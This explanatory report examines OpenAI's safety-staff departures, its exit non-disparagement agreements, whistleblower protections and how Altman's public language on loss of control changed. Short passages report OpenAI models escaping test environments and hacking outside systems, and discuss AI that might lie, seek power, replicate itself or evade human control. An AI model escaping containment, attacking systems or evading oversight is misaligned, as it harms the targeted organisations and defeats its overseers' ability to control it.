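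He announced his resignation on 23 October 2024, after more than six years at the company, and left two days later. According to Fortune, he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported that he also lacked time for research he thought important and found it hard to be impartial about an industry while working inside it. Rafieyan's *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* likewise reported that he left for independence and freedom to publish.

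He thought it reasonable for a company to put some restrictions on its researchers' papers, and he had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but he complained that the restrictions had become too tight for the work he wanted to do. Because he objected only to how strict the rules were, he is more credible than someone who objected to any review, but his complaint is also partly a matter of taste, since another researcher might have found the same rules tolerable.

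Much of the coverage focused on a different sentence from Brundage's announcement, in which he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, as quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. He thought the world was not ready either. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he defined readiness broadly, as being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI systems safely, securely and beneficially. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find his statement controversial, and that it was a separate question whether the company and the world were on course to be ready in time.

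If he was right about the leaders, they privately accepted in late 2024 that OpenAI was unprepared for the technology it was trying to build. If they softened their public statements, the reason would then have to be something other than a change of mind.

As he left, Brundage asked his colleagues to keep raising concerns inside OpenAI. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* quotes his warning that the company "won't make the right decisions if we succumb to groupthink". Kokotajlo had made a similar point in August, saying that the majority view and the incentives at an AI company shape what its staff consider reasonable. He was not surprised that each company's staff concluded the world would be better off if they won the race to AGI.

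Cunningham worked on OpenAI's economic research team, where he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, and left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. People sympathetic to him told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. At least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

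Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent staff a memo soon after Cunningham left. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes him as saying OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He argued that the company should lead responsibly and take responsibility for outcomes. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

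Kwon had a reasonable point, because a company that releases a technology has duties that a university department does not. But he did not answer the accusation that OpenAI held back unwelcome results. A larger research team could publish more papers and still avoid the awkward ones. The papers staff proposed, the changes reviewers asked for and the papers that never came out would all be needed to settle the matter, and none of them are public. The case against OpenAI rests mostly on Cunningham's message and unnamed sources.

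Cunningham joined METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he now measures AI capabilities and models recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He and Brundage both left for places where they could publish more freely, so the public may now hear some of the views they used to share inside OpenAI.

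Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint before either of them left. He told Goldman that people inside OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Three former employees, who had worked on AGI governance, policy and economics, therefore gave similar accounts over little more than a year. Their accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI's economic researchers had belonged to Brundage's team until 2024.

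These complaints fit the version of the claim in which concerned employees lose influence before they leave. If communications staff can decide what a safety researcher publishes, they presumably have at least as much say over what Altman publishes, and the researcher has less. This last step is an inference, since Brundage and Cunningham complained about limits on their own work and neither said that OpenAI had stopped asking him to comment on executives' drafts.

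### What the committees and teams could block

Within two weeks of disbanding the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. According to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, its members were Altman and three other directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and recommend improvements to the full board, after which OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it had adopted.

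Superalignment had been a research group, while the committee, which Morris described as having the same charge, did no research. In its original form, the committee could only make recommendations, and its members included the chief executive of the company they were reviewing. In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had begun training its next major model.

OpenAI strengthened the committee that September. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August, became its chair. OpenAI also gave it the authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee now had more formal power than the Superalignment team ever had, since Leike could not secure his own computing budget. But directors who meet occasionally depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong.

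Brundage and the AGI Readiness team could advise OpenAI's executives and board but could not veto their decisions. When he left, OpenAI closed the team, spread its members across the company, and moved some of its projects to a new group called Mission Alignment.

The Mission Alignment team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its name is misleading because it does not refer to alignment in the technical sense, and its purpose did not give it power over releases. Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, the same day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving, and he put Achiam in charge.

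OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Panda (2026) reported in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that the company called this a routine reorganisation. Joshua Achiam took the new title of chief futurist. He would work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company, to study how AI might change the world and what could go wrong. Achiam left less than six months later.

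Over about two years, the work of preparing OpenAI for AGI passed from a team that advised the board to a team of seven, and then to one man with a collaborator. Technical alignment research continued separately throughout, so the number of closed teams does not measure how much safety work OpenAI did. The closures do show that fewer people had a senior post whose main duty was raising long-term dangers with the executives.

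### The merger of safety and research in July 2026

By 2026, Johannes Heidecke led most of OpenAI's technical safety work. He had joined the company in 2021 and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. He was responsible for aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). After Vallone resigned, he also led her team until the company found a replacement.

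In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. WIRED reported that Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

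In his memo, Chen justified the change by writing that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. The Free Press Journal reported that the company also said safety staff needed a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a good case for this. If a model goes from training to release in a few months, safety researchers who first see it near the end have little time to find a problem, and fixing it may mean repeating the training. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that a separate safety department can also end up recording warnings that nobody acts on. And the safety teams ended up under Glaese, who came from alignment research rather than sales or product design.

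The same facts can support the opposite conclusion, because faster releases put managers under more pressure to overlook a doubtful test result, which makes an independent check more useful. Under the new arrangement, if Jain wanted to delay a model and the people building it disagreed, the dispute would go to Glaese and then to Chen, who are both responsible for research as well as safety. A head of safety who reported directly to the chief executive could at least tell him about the disagreement.

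Heidecke's safety teams could not stop a release on their own authority before or after the merger. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedures for testing models for catastrophic risks, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides. The board can overrule the decision. The merger changed who would argue the teams' case and how many managers stood between them and Altman.

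Axios, citing WIRED, reported that the teams overseeing the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" as the company was discovering that those models had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. Its leadership had already changed several times. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as its head in 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team.

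In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The change was part of a restructuring, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, and that all of them reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

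The two sides disagree mostly about how to describe the facts. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had assigned biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web, which added the company's denial to its own article, noted that this arrangement was not in dispute. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but, after about five months in charge of the team, moved to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement. The people and the work were still there, and Jain now seems to lead all of it, along with the rest of safety systems.

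It is unclear whether this made OpenAI less careful. Specialists in biology and hacking may do better work alongside others in their field. But there may be nobody below Jain responsible for noticing dangers that span specialities, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to get around human control.

In early August, after the reported breakup of the Preparedness team, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking capabilities. The team existed to inform this kind of decision, so the slowdown is some evidence that the breakup did not end the safety staff's influence. The company has not said who made the decision or whose warning prompted it. The safety staff may have kept their influence under the new structure, or Altman and the other executives may have acted because OpenAI's models had just attacked another company.

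## What were departing employees free to say?

Until May 2024, people who signed OpenAI's standard exit papers promised never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made the promise. A polite farewell from that period is therefore poor evidence of what its author thought.

### The exit agreement

The papers contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a former employee from criticising the company. An ordinary confidentiality agreement lets a researcher call her old employer reckless as long as she reveals no secrets. A non-disparagement clause prohibits that criticism even if she relies only on published facts.

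Vox revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the central passage the same day. The agreement banned departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

Vested equity is shares that an employee has already earned by working at the company for an agreed time. Companies often offer departing staff extra severance pay in return for a promise like this one, but OpenAI offered to let them keep their vested shares. This was unusual enough that a commenter on a LessWrong post by simeon_c at first assumed that a departing employee could only be talking about unvested shares. The commenter later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

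OpenAI's termination letter gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares. But in two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which is little time to find a lawyer and decide about what might be millions of dollars. Vox also found, according to Getahun, that OpenAI pushed back when at least two employees asked for more time.

One former employee refused the first agreement and got legal advice. According to Vox, OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would keep his shares but might be unable to sell them for years. This restriction was probably easier to defend in court than cancelling the shares, and it put almost as much pressure on him.

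Because the clause was secret, departing employees could not warn colleagues about it, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who kept quiet was content or bound by the clause. Another commenter on simeon_c's post had signed several confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and thought them reasonable, but he objected to secret non-disparagement agreements. He thought that signing one should probably disqualify a person from any role in which others might take their silence as a good sign.

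### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo declined to sign when he quit in April 2024. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI mattered more to them than the shares.

Kokotajlo estimated on simeon_c's post that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to a reader that this total included the equity. Time put the equity at approximately $2 million, which would make the family's net worth roughly $2.35 million with the shares and $350,000 without them. These totals are rough because Kokotajlo himself found the shares hard to value.

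By refusing, he kept the right to criticize the company publicly, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He also admitted that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired the same month, says he also refused to sign the exit papers and gave up equity worth close to a million dollars. Both men were unusually worried about where AI was heading and willing to take a loss that most people would not accept. An employee with milder doubts and a mortgage might well have signed.

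### Altman's apology and the release

On 18 May, Altman replied to Vox on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called himself "genuinely embarrassed".

Four days later Vox published the documents. Gizmodo took them as a sign that Altman did know, since he and other senior executives had signed papers that used equity as leverage over former employees. Altman had signed incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to cancel shares or block their sale. Jason Kwon had signed termination letters demanding the release. Kwon told staff that the language dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

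Altman's signature on the incorporation papers does not prove that he was lying, because a chief executive may sign such papers without reading every clause. But OpenAI's staff had been enforcing the terms by email that spring, and one told a departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book". At the very least, OpenAI's leaders had not asked why its former employees never criticised it.

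On 23 May OpenAI gave way and promised former employees in a memo that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and remove them from its standard paperwork. Under that promise, Kokotajlo should have kept his shares, though he had expected to lose them when he made his choice.

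OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was freeing "a majority" of past employees. Nobody outside OpenAI knows who remained bound. Senior people have the most bargaining power when they leave, so they are the most likely to have mutual clauses. Their views of Altman and his colleagues would also be the most informative.

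OpenAI also did not promise that critics could always sell their shares. When Vox asked, the company said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. That answer covers someone who joins a competitor, but it is unclear whether it also covers someone who testifies against OpenAI.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

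On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the release, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed several dangers, including "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that AI companies know a great deal about these risks, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to tell governments what they know.

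Eleven of the signatories had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen were anonymous, all of them from OpenAI:

| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody still employed at OpenAI signed the letter by name. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had also worked at Anthropic. He said he had nothing particular to warn about at either company and wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

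The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with a person's vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

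OpenAI had just conceded much of the letter's first principle. The fourth was the most contentious, and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team who signed the letter, tried to narrow it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguished trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of information that a company merely keeps private. The larger group includes internal discussions and details of safety measures that bring no competitive advantage. On his reading, an employee could reveal that managers had overruled a failed safety test without helping anyone build the model.

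Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the demand would backfire. He argued that staff at AI companies had talked openly about catastrophe for years, with their leaders' support, because everyone trusted them not to leak. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings," he wrote, addressing employees who announce that they may later expose a launch. This is a serious objection, because a stronger right to speak publicly could leave safety staff shut out of the meetings where decisions are made. But keeping concerns inside the company did not reliably give staff influence either. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

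Others complained that the letter contained too little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the group accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories could point to their confidentiality agreements, which were part of what they were protesting, but the public still could not check the accusation.

### The complaint to the SEC

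In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to seek permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that the SEC pays for tips. Federal rules forbid companies from hindering people who want to report possible securities violations. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

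The complaint concerned employees' freedom to approach the SEC, whereas Kokotajlo had paid for the freedom to criticise the company in public. A person can have the first without the second. The SEC is also an odd place to send a warning about misalignment, because misalignment falls outside its remit unless, for example, the company has misled investors about it.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts. The "Right to Warn" signatories objected that many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated, so people who reported them would not be protected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) identified the same gap, because a company may do something dangerous, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law. The report, which California's governor had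 requested, includes "clear whistleblower protections" among its principles as a way to learn what companies do not disclose. Miles Brundage and Helen Toner were among the experts who reviewed a draft.

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other rule. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

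The protection is narrower than what was requested in the letter. It does not cover talking to a journalist or posting on X, where Leike made his views public. It also may not cover an economist such as Tom Cunningham, whose job was not to manage safety incidents. Employees outside the protected group must rely on ordinary whistleblower law, which focuses on illegal conduct.

SB 53 also makes it illegal for large developers to break some of their safety promises. They must publish a safety framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. An employee who reports a violation is therefore reporting a breach of the law. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider"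 or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an employee will struggle to show that it violated its framework by continuing development.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report illegal acts or substantial dangers to public safety, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive those protections. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

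The European Union has instead applied its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act, with protection starting in August 2026. This protection also depends on a breach of law, but the AI Act makes more conduct unlawful because it imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The directive is likely to be of limited use to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

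### How assessors grade the companies

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores cover risk management as a whole, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company treats its critics badly.

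Some of the individual scores are more relevant to whether a worried employee has anyone to tell. One criterion was having a senior executive dedicated to risk, who could hear a concern without also being responsible for the product. Anthropic scored 75% on it. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

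The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covered whistleblowing in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Of the seven companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the scandal over its exit agreements. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, and a published policy doesn't show how a manager will react when an employee speaks up.

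### How much the departures can prove

Saunders's case shows that silence can mislead. He resigned in February 2024 and announced it on LessWrong without giving a reason. When someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". That September, after the release, Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Anyone counting protest resignations that spring would have left him out. He may have had other reasons to keep quiet, such as wanting time to think, but an observer could not have known.

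Some departing employees said publicly that they were free to criticize their former employer. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI for the Institute for Law & AI, said he had no non-disparagement obligation to the company. If everyone who was free to speak did the same, the absence of such a statement would suggest that a former employee was under an obligation.

The people who do speak are likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues, better able to afford the loss, or less interested in working for another AI company, so they are not a random sample of those who leave. The estimate Kokotajlo gave Goldman implied about 14 departures from AGI safety work. If four of those people had publicly criticised the company, even honest testimony from them would not show how many of the others shared their worry. Worry could then account for anywhere from 29% of the departures, if only those four were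 worried, to 100%, if everyone was.

Statements made after 23 May 2024 deserve more trust, because most former employees no longer risked their vested shares by criticising OpenAI. When John Schulman denied in August 2024 that he was leaving over a lack of support, the standard non-disparagement clause was no longer a reason to doubt him. But many former employees still own shares and lose money if the company's value falls. Quartz reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

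A large financial stake does not stop every former employee from criticising AI companies. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, advised his former colleagues on X to sell their shares if they could, because he thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. Soon afterwards he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares and could not sell them until some time after the company listed on the stock market. The shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, so he had plenty to lose by speaking. His complaint was about business rather than safety, however, and his new company hopes to sell training data to the same companies he called overvalued.

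## Did OpenAI's language follow the departures?

OpenAI's exit agreements limited what people could say after they left. The executives who stayed were free to talk about loss of control, and they spoke publicly often enough between July 2023 and June 2026 that their statements can be compared with the dates their colleagues left.

In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced the Superalignment team in some of OpenAI's starkest language. According to the 2023 profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman also admitted that the future was uncertain and "beset with serious dangers".

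The later evidence consists of essays, company documents and live remarks. Altman signed the four essays: *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), *Reflections* (January 2025), *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) and *Ten years* (December 2025). Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) described the first as a manifesto. OpenAI named no individual authors for two longer documents, *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) and *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). Altman's live remarks include several interviews at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 and a speech at India's AI summit in 2026, which Stocktwits covered in *Sam Altman Urges Caution On Superintelligent AI*.

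| Date | Statement | On loss of control | Exits since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever announce the Superalignment team | Superintelligence could lead to "human extinction"; OpenAI has no solution for "preventing it from going rogue" | |
| January 2024 | Altman at Davos | AGI "will change the world much less than we all think", but alignment needs new techniques | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lose their board seats |
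| May 2024 | Altman and Brockman answer Leike | Scalable oversight is a hard problem; no mention of superintelligence or extinction | Saunders, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Sutskever, Leike |
| September 2024 | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | No answer to the fear that AI could turn on its creators | Schulman |
| January 2025 | Altman, *Reflections* | Nothing | Brundage, Weng, Campbell, Adler |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment* | A misaligned AI might "undermine human control" | |
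| May 2025 | Altman's Senate testimony | He spoke against requiring government approval before a model's release | |
| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | "Solve the alignment problem", with social media feeds as the example | |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, *AI progress and recommendations* | Risks of superintelligence are "potentially catastrophic"; nobody should deploy it without being able to "robustly align and control" it | Cunningham |
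| December 2025 | Altman, *Ten years* | Nothing | |
| Early 2026 | Altman at India's AI summit | Urged caution and humility about superintelligence | Vallone; Beiermeister and Hitzig at about the same time |

The essays are better evidence of omission than the interviews, because Altman chose their subjects himself instead of answering someone else's questions. News From The States reported that when Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve asked him how AI would change work, he talked about jobs. That answer should not be counted as silence about loss of control. The Senate testimony is also limited as evidence, because a person can fear losing control of AI and still think government approval is a bad remedy.

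### When did the tone soften?

Altman's tone changed at Davos, four months before Leike and Sutskever resigned. He said AGI would be a "surprisingly continuous thing" that would arrive through yearly improvements. When it came, he said, "the world will freak out for two weeks" and then go back to normal. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI two months after OpenAI drama* (2024) contrasted this with his February 2023 warning about the "grievous harm" a misaligned superintelligence could cause.

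If the resignations of May 2024 had caused the change, it should have come after them, but Leike still ran the Superalignment team at the time of the Davos remarks in January. The remarks therefore favour the version of the claim in which concerned employees lost influence before they left. Sutskever's position was weaker still. That week Altman told Axios that he wasn't sure of the exact status of Sutskever's employment, according to Morrone (2024), in *Axios AI+*, so he was probably not asking Sutskever to read drafts.

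Departures could still explain the change in OpenAI's language if they include those from the board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their seats in November 2023, and Altman had thanked both for their help with the February 2023 text. Their replacements included Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. VentureBeat pointed out that most of the directors responsible for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI were gone. The Davos remarks rule out May 2024 as the start of the change, but they can't show whether the directors' departure or the researchers' loss of standing mattered more.

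Altman was also less reassuring at Davos than the best-known quotations suggest. In the session summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024), he said that current alignment techniques would not scale to much more powerful systems and that "we're going to need to invent new things". Leike and Sutskever had made the same technical point six months earlier. Unlike them, Altman did not mention extinction, and he also spoke of "room for optimism" and praised the "massive progress" in alignment between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

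Davos is also hard to use as a turning point because Altman was speaking to business leaders, and he had already turned from loss of control to misuse in live conversation a year earlier, before any of these exits. Comparing his prepared texts avoids this problem but dates the change much less precisely. He and his co-founders warned of existential risk in May 2023, and he published the much more optimistic *Intelligence Age* in September 2024. The change in his essays could have come at any time in those sixteen months, which include both the board fight and the resignations.

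Some of the softening seems to have come after May 2024. At Davos, Altman thought alignment needed inventions that did not exist. In *The Intelligence Age* he wrote, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." He probably meant technical obstacles of every kind, so the two remarks are not exactly equivalent. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* quotes him conceding that the new age brought "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges". But Axios noted that he didn't try to counter the fear, still held by many experts, that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators.

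OpenAI's language then became franker, which neither version of the claim predicts. In November 2025 OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and asked "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI approached recursive self-improvement. By then Leike, Sutskever, Schulman, Brundage, Adler and about half of Kokotajlo's original group of 30 had left. If OpenAI's frankness depended on those people, it should have stayed low.

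### Who signed the strongest warnings?

OpenAI's strongest language disappeared after the people who wrote it left. Leike and Sutskever signed the July 2023 announcement and credited Leopold Aschenbrenner as a contributor, and all three had left by the middle of May 2024. None of the five essays and documents from 2025 in the table contains the words "extinction", "existential" or "rogue". Aschenbrenner continued to use such language after he left. In his 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that without a concerted effort nobody could guarantee that superintelligence "won't go rogue", and that AI systems might learn to lie or seek power because these are successful strategies.

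But this result is partly a direct effect of the departures, since OpenAI could hardly go on publishing Sutskever's warnings after he had left. Altman's language is more informative because he stayed throughout and had signed alarming statements of his own in 2015 and 2023.

Altman's idea of misalignment became milder. In February 2023 he wrote that it could cause grievous harm to the world. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he still made solving the alignment problem the first step towards a good future, and defined it as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. But he wrote that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI", because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. People can close a social media app. Altman also warned that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions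 of people" could do a great deal of damage. That danger grows with the number of users, whereas the danger that worried him in 2015 grew with the power of the machine.

He also wrote about recursive self-improvement differently in 2025. A decade earlier, he had given it as his reason for thinking events could get out of control very quickly. Now he wrote that researchers were already using AI to build better AI, called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and listed it among the things that would speed up progress.

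Readers with very different politics noticed the reassurance in Altman's essay. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi thought Altman was "trying to convince us that everything is going to be fine" when the default was the opposite. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the newsletter Faster, Please!, which favours rapid technological growth, also took the essay as an attempt to persuade, beginning with a title that made superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane.

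The acknowledgments are a hint about who read the drafts. In 2023 Altman and his co-authors thanked people who worked on safety, policy and governance for their help. In *Reflections*, Altman thanked the journalist Josh Tyrangiel for "sort of prompting this", and he named no readers in *The Gentle Singularity* or *Ten years*. Safety staff may have stopped seeing his drafts, but he may also have stopped listing his readers, or written these more personal pieces without any.

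The unsigned document of November 2025 also doesn't support the simple version of the claim, whether Altman or safety staff wrote its warnings. If Altman wrote them, he still feared superintelligence, and if safety staff did, such people still had influence after the departures.

Five weeks later, Altman marked OpenAI's tenth anniversary with an essay saying he had "never felt more optimistic" about its research and products. He thought the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within another ten years, and didn't say what would happen if people couldn't control it. He wrote that the world had "done a good job so far of mitigating the potential downsides". No change of staff explains such a difference in five weeks. People write cheerful things for anniversaries, and that applies to *Reflections* too, which Altman wrote for ChatGPT's second birthday.

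### Did misalignment fade more than misuse?

If OpenAI's leaders spoke differently because they had lost alignment researchers, they should have said less about misalignment but no less about misuse. Altman's essays don't follow this pattern. He discussed neither misalignment nor misuse in *Reflections* or *Ten years*. In *The Gentle Singularity* he discussed alignment but not criminals or terrorists using AI. The downsides Axios found in *The Intelligence Age* were disruption to jobs and the possibility that, without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource "that wars get fought over". Altman was writing less about danger in general, and his discussion of misuse shrank at least as much as his discussion of misalignment.

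OpenAI's documents changed little. In February 2023, Altman listed the risks of AGI as "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". In March 2025, OpenAI listed human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, making the middle item more specific. It also wrote that people must be able to intervene and switch systems off even if those systems could "autonomously replicate" or change their objectives. It was cautious about assuming that current training methods would produce aligned models by default, and said that using AI's growing intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven". OpenAI was therefore still publishing alignment researchers' concerns ten months after the Superalignment team closed.

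In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi wrote that OpenAI was planning for a future in which AI remains a "mere tool", which he thought was sensible for the present but "Obvious Nonsense" as a long-term outlook. His criticism applies well to the sections on following instructions and reflecting human values. It is less fair to the passage on replication, because an AI that copies itself and changes its goals is more than a mere tool. But that passage is short and comes late in a long document that far fewer people will have read than Altman's blog.

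Changes to OpenAI's technical rules also count against the claim. When the company revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, Fortune (2025) reported. Persuasion is largely a misuse risk, as when a government uses AI to produce propaganda. Altman had taken it seriously, predicting in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting to a different change. The company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular use. He was glad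 overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

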